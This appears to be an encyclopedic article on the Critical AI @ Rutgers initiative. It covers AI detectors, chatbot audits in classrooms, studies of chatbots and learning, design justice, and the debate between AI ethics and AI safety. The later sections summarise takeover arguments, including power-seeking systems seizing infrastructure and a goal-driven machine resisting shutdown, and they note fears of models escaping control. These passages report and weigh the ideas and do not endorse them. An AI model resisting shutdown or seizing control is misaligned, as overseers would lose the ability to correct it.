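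The group also advises teachers to avoid AI detectors, or at least to discount them as evidence of cheating. Detectors can flag innocent students and miss guilty ones, and some are biased against non-native English speakers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of essays from an English test for foreign students. The guide's statement that no current detector is reliable was probably too sweeping by 2025. That August, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago reported that one commercial detector, Pangram, almost never wrongly flagged passages of medium length or longer. But even a detector that wrongly flags one honest essay in 200 would flag 50 in every 10,000. The group suggests that teachers instead have a conversation in which the student explains how she wrote the piece.

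### Auditing a chatbot

The most distinctive teaching idea is to treat students as researchers rather than consumers. They probe a model with carefully varied prompts and record its responses. Goodlad's 2023 slides point to a course by the philosopher Daniel Estrada at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, and his syllabus shows how a class can turn probing into an audit.

*AI Ethics* (Estrada, 2023) requires no prior computer science and spends its first nine weeks on the history of computing, neural networks, fairness and policy. Students read "Gender Shades", the 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial face-analysis software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The class then practises on a case study about smile-detection software. From mid-November, groups conduct an informal external audit of a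 popular system, probably ChatGPT or the image generator DALL-E, without access to the company's data or code.

Each group divides into a scoping team and a testing team. The students assess the system's likely effects on society and complete a chart for failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering. Engineers list the ways a product could fail and commonly score each for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A group might give "invents a court case" 8 for severity, 3 for frequency and 7 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 168. "Refuses a harmless question" might score 2, 4 and 1, which multiply to 8. The group would then test for invented cases first. After two weeks of testing, the students present their results and a plan to fix the faults. The project counts for a fifth of the grade, and students grade one another's contributions.

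Such an audit avoids the mistake that Offert and Dhaliwal call benchmark casuistry, because students must plan their tests and cannot stop at one embarrassing answer. It also requires them to use the product heavily, which blurs the contrast between researchers and users. The Rutgers group suggests that employers may value these skills more than practice in generating text. That is plausible, but it is a guess, and the guide cites no trial comparing students who audit chatbots with students who simply use them.

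### Conrad's bill of rights

Good teaching policies are of little use if a university buys a system without asking its teachers. Kathryn Conrad, a professor of English at the University of Kansas, addressed this in *A Blueprint For An AI Bill of Rights For Education* (2023), which *Critical AI* put online in July 2023 as a preview, according to eCampus News' *Author outlines a 'Bill of Rights' for AI in education* (2023). Conrad starts from five principles that the Biden White House published in October 2022: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. She wants legislators to make them binding, and adds rights for education.

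| Right | Holder | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Input on purchasing | Educators | A say before the institution buys or introduces an AI system that affects education |
| Input on policies | Educators | A say in the institution's rules, in person or through representatives |
| Professional development | Educators | Institutional support for training in critical AI literacy |
| Autonomy | Educators | The choice whether and how to use AI in their courses, with no penalty for refusing |
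| Guidance | Students | Clear rules on which tools suit which assignment |
| Consultation | Students | Freedom to ask about AI without falling under suspicion |
| Privacy and creative control | Students | A way out of assignments that expose their creative work to surveillance or unpaid use |
| Appeal | Students | A chance to contest a charge of misuse and show their work |
| Notice | Students | Knowledge of any automated assessment, and the choice of a human assessor |
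| Protection of legal rights | Both | No AI system that infringes their legal rights |

Conrad wants developers to train language models on ethically obtained data and design them with teachers and students; she does not want the models banned. The rights she proposes for teachers and students can conflict. A teacher's autonomy includes the freedom to require a chatbot, which a student may object to using. Conrad makes the teacher's freedom conditional on the student's rights, but she lets students opt out only of assignments that put creative work at risk. The Rutgers guide for students goes further and recommends a right to opt out of any assignment that uses such tools.

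The blueprint is not binding, and the White House document behind it was never enforceable either. The blueprint has had some influence on other educators. *An AI Bill of Rights for Educators* (Amendola, Bass and colleagues, 2024), written for the EngageAI Institute, cites it. In April 2026 the advocacy group Student Defense (2026) released a "Student AI Bill of Rights" and called it the first of its kind for higher education, although Conrad had published rights for university students nearly three years earlier.

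### Do chatbots harm learning?

Critical AI @ Rutgers cites several studies to show that chatbots can damage learning. The most informative is a field experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues released in 2024, with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised it and then took an exam without help. For the practice, the researchers gave one group only their books and notes, and a second group GPT-4 in a form much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer, and was supplied with teachers' solutions and lists of common mistakes.

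During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without one, and pupils with the hint-giving tutor did 127% better. On the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had worked without one. Many had just asked it for the answer. Pupils who had used the hint-giving tutor did about as well as the pupils with books.

The Rutgers guide reports that high schoolers taught mathematics by chatbot "experienced substantial learning loss". This was true of students who used the ordinary chatbot, but not of those who used the tutor. The guide omits this distinction, which matters to teachers because the experiment suggests that the harm depends on how the software responds to a request for help. Still, the experiment gives enthusiasts little support, since the tutor improved students' performance in practice by 127% but produced no measurable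 gain on the exam.

In a 2025 study, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab asked 54 adults to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members had difficulty quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. This is not surprising, because people remember little of what they did not compose. The study is small, and connectivity during a task does not measure what someone has learned.

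Harsh Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with a total of 1,100 people. In one, participants thought of unusual uses for everyday objects; in the other, they looked for a word that connected three others. A language model gave some participants ideas or answers and coached others, while the rest worked alone. The help improved performance while it lasted. Everyone then worked unaided, and the guide quotes the finding that people without prior exposure to the model "consistently performed better". Coaching therefore does not guarantee against harm. But the tasks were brief puzzles for adults, so the experiments cannot show how a semester of chatbot use affects a student's imagination.

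Other controlled trials found gains. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard published one in 2025, with 194 students in an introductory physics course. Each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving, which is already more effective than a lecture. The median gain with the tutor was more than twice the gain in the class, and the typical student spent less time on the lesson. Kestin's team had carefully instructed the tutor to take students through a problem one step at a time, and had given it worked solutions so that it would not have to rely on its own calculations.

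In Nigeria, a World Bank team led by Martín De Simone tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils used GPT-4 with a teacher's guidance. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control group on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills, a large effect for so short a programme. But the control group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching. In a British trial that Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi reported in late 2025, 165 pupils received mathematics help by text message, either from human tutors or from a Google model whose messages human tutors checked before sending. Pupils helped by the supervised model were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem on the next topic than those helped by human tutors alone. The trial was exploratory, and both companies had an interest in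 the result.

In the successful trials, unlike with the ordinary chatbot in Turkey, someone had arranged for the pupil to do the thinking, whether through an instruction to reveal one step at a time, a teacher in the room or a tutor who read each message. When people could get the answer by asking, they often did, and they learned less. The Turkish experiment was a stricter test than the Nigerian one because its comparison group, pupils with books, had the same lesson and the same time to practise. All these trials measured results over weeks or less.

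The evidence supports the Rutgers group's warning to universities against handing students a general-purpose chatbot and calling it a tutor. It does not support the claim that language models harm learning in general, and the tutors that worked ran on the same commercial models that the group distrusts. Better models will not remove the problem by themselves. The ordinary chatbot in Turkey was right only about half the time, and students would be even more tempted to copy from one that was always right. The evidence is thinnest on college writing, Goodlad's main concern. The trials that found gains were in physics, mathematics and basic English, where a tutor can hold back a correct answer. An essay has no such answer, and a hint about its argument may give away what the student needed to work out.

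### Design justice and the Pretoria institute

Students who learn to question a product still leave its design to the company. Design justice is the principle that the people a technology affects should lead its design, and that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. The best-known account is Sasha Costanza-Chock's book *Design Justice* (2020), which begins at an airport scanner. The operator presses a button for a male or a female passenger, and the machine compares the passenger's body with a statistical norm for that sex. Costanza-Chock, who is trans and nonbinary, sets off an alarm whichever button the operator presses, and then has to be searched. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, because the designers had assumed two kinds of body and nobody the assumption would hurt was in a position to object.

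Costanza-Chock asks who took part in a design, who benefited from it and who was harmed. Consulting people near the end is not enough, because by then the designers have defined the problem. Goodlad and Bode had made a similar complaint about engineers inviting philosophers to add guardrails. The principle is easiest to apply when the affected group is identifiable, such as passengers whom a scanner misreads. A general-purpose chatbot affects almost everyone, and its users want incompatible things from it, so someone still has to decide whose wishes count.

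The initiative took up the idea in Design Justice AI, a project that Goodlad led with a $250,000 grant from the Mellon Foundation. The partners were the University of Pretoria, the Australian National University and the University of Connecticut's Humanities Institute, according to UConn Today's *Design Justice AI Initiative Encourages International Collaboration on Emerging Questions* (2023). They planned to fund up to 20 scholars from different disciplines. Michael Lynch, the philosopher who directed the Connecticut institute, said they needed to work out how to use generative AI "in a way that reflects our better selves". This is a more hopeful view of the technology than the one in the Rutgers teaching guide, which mostly explains why students might refuse it.

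The project's main event was a Global Humanities Institute in Pretoria in July 2024, part of a programme that Mellon funds through the Consortium of Humanities Centers and Institutes. Speakers at a plenary session on accountability and online safety included Abeba Birhane and Brittney Cooper, a scholar of Black women's history. The choice of Pretoria also reflected an interest in languages that have little digital text. Developers who mostly speak English build systems that work poorly in many African languages, and the Pretoria researchers wanted to examine the assumptions behind those systems.

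A follow-up took place at Rutgers on 8 and 9 May 2025. Critical AI @ Rutgers' *Events* (2021), a page the initiative has kept updating, lists four panels for the first day. Vukosi Marivate of Pretoria and Happy Buzaaba of Princeton discussed how to adapt large language models to African languages. Wes Taylor and Nour Arafat of the Design Justice Network, an organisation of designers and activists, spoke about applying the network's principles to AI. The third panel covered subjects from Indigenous philosophies to Dostoevsky. In the fourth, the anthropologist Webb Keane joined Goodlad and Stone to consider how anthropology and comparative literature might help benchmark machine intelligence. On the second day, the public could attend a "DiscoTECH", a kind of science fair with art and music, at the university's art museum. The artist Molly Crabapple gave the keynote lecture.

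Most of this work involved scholars discussing design rather than leading it. The work on African languages comes closest to what Costanza-Chock describes, because researchers with ties to the affected communities are changing the models. It also depends on language models being worth adapting, a premise viewed with suspicion in much of the initiative's teaching material.

### Design Justice Labs and the cancelled grant

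Design Justice Labs applies the same approach to teaching. It publishes peer-reviewed, open-access teaching resources and student-led research projects. Its first student fellows, supported by a Rutgers chancellor's programme, showed their work at the DiscoTECH. According to Critical AI @ Rutgers (2025), Goodlad and Stoerger ran two workshops on assessment and academic integrity in autumn 2025, which teachers could count towards a badge in teaching critical AI literacies.

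The poster for an earlier session, Design Justice Labs' *Workshop on Teaching and Generative AI* (January 2025), describes the Labs as "NEH-funded and campus-supported". The NEH grant that Goodlad lost that April was probably the Labs' grant, though her profile does not identify it. UCHRI attributes the cancellation to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. The May events still went ahead, so the Labs evidently did not depend on federal money alone.

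Hers was one of more than 1,400 humanities grants that DOGE ended. In May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled the mass termination unlawful and permanently blocked the government from enforcing it, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). The Authors Guild and other plaintiffs had sued over cuts worth more than $100 million, according to PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026). McMahon found that the cuts violated free speech and equal protection. She also criticised DOGE's use of ChatGPT in deciding which grants to end, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026).

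## Artificial general intelligence, existential risk and AI safety

The Critical AI @ Rutgers teaching guide covers AI's current harms over several pages and discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI) mostly in footnotes. AGI usually means an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, but researchers disagree about how many tasks and how to test them. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) describes a system that can solve different kinds of problem without training on data from each field, a lower standard that a model could meet and still be unable to do most jobs.

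The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. It covers human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a permanent world dictatorship would count. Grba points out that Bostrom's definition also covers a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly but never made major technological progress. The worry about AI, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil summarise it, is that power-seeking systems could seize control of critical infrastructure or of humanity as a whole. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, is one reason to care about such risks, though not the only one.

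AI safety is research and policy meant to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm or escaping human control. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, contrasts AI safety with AI ethics, which deals with bias, privacy, copyright and energy use in present systems. Most of Critical AI's work is AI ethics in his sense.

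### What the initiative has published

Critical AI @ Rutgers states no formal position on existential risk, longtermism or AI safety in its self-description or the guide. The closest it comes is a footnote that calls AGI a "poorly defined concept often leveraged for marketing purposes" and ties it to the history of eugenics. The note refers readers to "Beyond Chatbot-K" and to a 2024 article by Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. Another footnote repeats a journalist's warning that investors have bet so much on AGI that failure could cause an economic depression.

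The group's reading list includes a 2023 essay in *Scientific American* by Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who want people to focus on the harm AI already does and ignore "end-of-humanity hype". They begin with wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, and accuse AI companies of diverting regulators' attention. Listing the essay does not mean the group endorses all of it, but the list has nothing by Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks who take extinction seriously. A teacher who relied on the list would see only one side of the debate.

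In her August 2026 interview with University of California Press, Goodlad described a political danger from a few "tech oligarchs", some of them openly authoritarian, who want to buy elections and prevent regulation. She also placed eugenics among the nineteenth century's attempts to measure and rank intelligence, but she did not discuss AGI or extinction.

The initiative has been more open to the subject at its events. According to the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science, the February 2022 workshop paired an essay on markets with "Reward is Enough", a 2021 paper by researchers at DeepMind. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher score. It hypothesises that maximising that score, or reward, could be enough to produce general intelligence. A squirrel that maximises the food it eats, for example, needs to recognise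 nuts, remember where it buried them and outwit other squirrels.

On 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the group co-hosted a lecture by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to Critical AI @ Rutgers' *Toward a Foundation for AGI* (2022), he was to ask whether language models were an adequate basis for AGI and what a better one would look like. Both questions presuppose that AGI is a sensible goal.

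Members of the journal's boards have been blunter elsewhere. In May 2026, Bender and Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held on AI as an existential threat. They called the panel part of his "descent into doomerism". Bender was speaking for herself, not for the journal.

The guide and the authors it recommends suggest an argument that runs roughly like this:

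1. AGI is too poorly defined to be a scientific goal or a basis for policy.
2. The pursuit of AGI grew out of eugenic and longtermist ideas and still carries their assumptions.
3. Talk of extinction flatters the companies and distracts people from actually existing harms.
4. Public attention and regulation therefore belong on those harms.

### A goal without a definition

Several researchers inside the field accept the complaint about definitions. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps that the goal creates for researchers. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people assume they share an aim because they use the same word. Margaret Mitchell, who sits on one of the journal's boards, is a co-author.

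Bender had made a related point about measurement in a Critical AI workshop in March 2022. She and four colleagues had named a paper after a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms hold odd, limited collections, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper argues that well-known AI benchmarks resemble the museum because researchers treat a high score on a finite set of pictures or sentences, assembled for a particular purpose, as progress towards general ability.

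This is a good reason to distrust any company that announces AGI on the strength of a test, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because the main argument for existential risk does not depend on the term "AGI". In Häggström's version, developers could, in the not too distant future, build a machine vastly better than people at whatever abilities matter for taking over the world. Unless they align its goals with human values, it may pursue other goals at our expense.

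Häggström supports the last step with two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have a pointless goal. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals are useful for nearly every final goal. For example, a machine built to make paperclips would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then make no more paperclips.

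Grba objects that a program designed to optimise a given goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. This misses the argument, which treats domination only as a means to the goal. His stronger objection is that Bostrom took superintelligence to be obviously plausible without explaining how it would arise. Häggström replies that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search and is unlikely to have found the best possible design. His reply supports the claim that superintelligence is possible, but it provides little evidence about when it might arrive or whether a trained model would pursue a goal as single-mindedly as the imaginary paperclip maker.

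### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres argue that the drive for AGI comes from a cluster of seven movements. They coined the acronym TESCREAL because listing the movements and their leading figures had become unmanageable, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of body and mind |
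| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, devoted to growth without limit |
| Singularitarianism | Machine intelligence will bring an abrupt break in history |
| Cosmism | Humans and their machines should spread through the universe and reshape it |
| Rationalism | An online community that tries to reason better, often about AI |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
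| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, summarises the thesis that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. According to DAIR, racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the builders use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

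Parts of this history are well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, Crary (2026) recounts that Bostrom joined the Extropians' email list as a graduate student and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and she credits him with the first formulation of longtermism. His 2002 paper on existential risk includes an entry on "dysgenic" pressures, the eugenic fear that less gifted people would have more children, although he expected other developments to make the question irrelevant.

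However, an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also pioneered statistical correlation, which researchers now use to measure bias in AI systems. The method's connection to Galton does not invalidate their results. The history has more bearing on what people mean by intelligence. A company that promises a superior intelligence relies on some ranking of abilities, and it is fair to ask who made that ranking and who is at the bottom of it.

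The acronym also makes the movements look more uniform than they are. David Wood, a transhumanist and former technology executive, asks in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* whether being a "T" makes him an "ESCREAL" too. Häggström is harsher and accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology". He also says they quoted Hinton as saying that extinction is a more serious threat than discrimination, but cut his call to confront discrimination urgently. Still, Häggström concedes that Torres is partly right about the sociology. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public warning about extinction in 2023 and kept racing to develop AI.

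### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The Center for AI Safety published that warning, a single sentence, in May 2023. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. Marcus has come to a similar view of its effects. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people nominally independent of the companies gave them free publicity by proclaiming that language models would soon change the world. He adds that they also helped persuade the White House that the models were critical to national survival.

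A warning about AI can be correct even if it also serves as advertising. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and his argument does not depend on what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gains by agreeing with him.

Whether the warnings distract people from AI ethics is an empirical question. Häggström points out that attention to AI safety could reduce attention to AI ethics if the total were fixed, but could increase it if people became more interested in AI's dangers generally. He cites two early studies. Grunewald found that several measures of attention to AI ethics rose over the rest of 2023 after that spring's warnings, though other events could explain the rise. In Friedrich's experiment, people who first read about AI safety were more supportive of work on ethical problems.

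Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published a much larger test in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more worried about the immediate harms.

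So the distraction claim is probably false of ordinary readers, at least in the short run. But critics are often concerned with how legislators spend their time and where foundations send their money, which a survey taken after a few headlines can't measure. Müller and Spielkamp report in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship programme placed a fellow in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't yet show diversion, because the money might never have gone to studies of bias or labour anyway.

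### AlgorithmWatch's middle position

In 2025, Müller and Spielkamp set out the view of AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group. The group takes long-term risks seriously but opposes focusing only on AGI. It wants governments to act now on companies' power over citizens, partly because strong institutions would also be better able to handle later risks.

Müller and Spielkamp object mainly to an expected-value calculation. If the future could contain 10 quadrillion people and a project would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, the expected benefit is 10 billion lives. That is more than the number of people now alive, so by this reasoning no hospital or civil rights law could ever be worth as much. Müller and Spielkamp reply that the probability is only somebody's opinion, unlike the observed frequency of heads in coin tosses. They add that human rights and dignity do not belong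 in such a calculation at all.

The second reply is stronger than the first. Nobody has frequency data for unprecedented events, and Müller and Spielkamp also offer an opinion about a probability. They call it comparably plausible that rights violations could erode democracy, prevent coordination and so leave humanity unable to deal with an existential threat, and they may be right.

Häggström would prefer to leave longtermism out of the public debate. If AI might kill people alive today, the case for reducing that risk does not depend on future generations. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 8 million of the world's 8 billion people in expectation. The size of the risk is still disputed, but even someone who cares only about people alive today has a reason to find out how large it is.

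Häggström regards AI ethics and AI safety as natural allies against accelerationists, who fear regulation more than they fear AI. He draws on the blogger Scott Alexander, who observed in 2022 that companies could not stop ChatGPT from producing racist slurs. People who want less racist AI and people who fear extinction both need companies to control what they build. The Rutgers group already uses some of the safety researchers' vocabulary. In the guide, it describes GPT models as "misaligned" for reliable human use and credits the point to researchers at OpenAI.

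### A bill that both camps could support

The overlap is clearest on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have protected whistleblowers and required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. Following the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, the Rutgers group calls the bill a "modest" measure of commonsense regulation and deplores the lobbying against it.

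The group discusses the bill in terms of concentrated power and lack of transparency, and does not mention the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent. Yet the bill's "critical harms" included mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million in damage. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction. People with different fears could support the same bill because most of its provisions required companies to disclose what they were doing and be accountable for it.

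OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which counts against the claim that talk of catastrophe serves the companies. A critic can answer that executives like discussing distant dangers but oppose laws to address them. That is plausible, but it means accepting that laws against catastrophic risk can restrain the companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, although the guide's autumn 2025 version still treats its outcome as undecided. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

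### Anthropic's delayed release

Present and predicted harms are not always easy to distinguish. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that in April Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability and gave it only to selected corporations. The company's executives also worried that the most advanced systems might escape human control.

Hacking concerns both camps. Criminals already break into the computers of hospitals and banks, so a model that makes this easier would add to an existing harm. Large cyberattacks were also among the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

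The claim that language models understand nothing makes little difference here, because a program can break into a server without understanding the commands it runs. A company that wants to look powerful might also benefit from calling its model too dangerous for general release, but outsiders can judge that claim only if someone other than the company can test the model.
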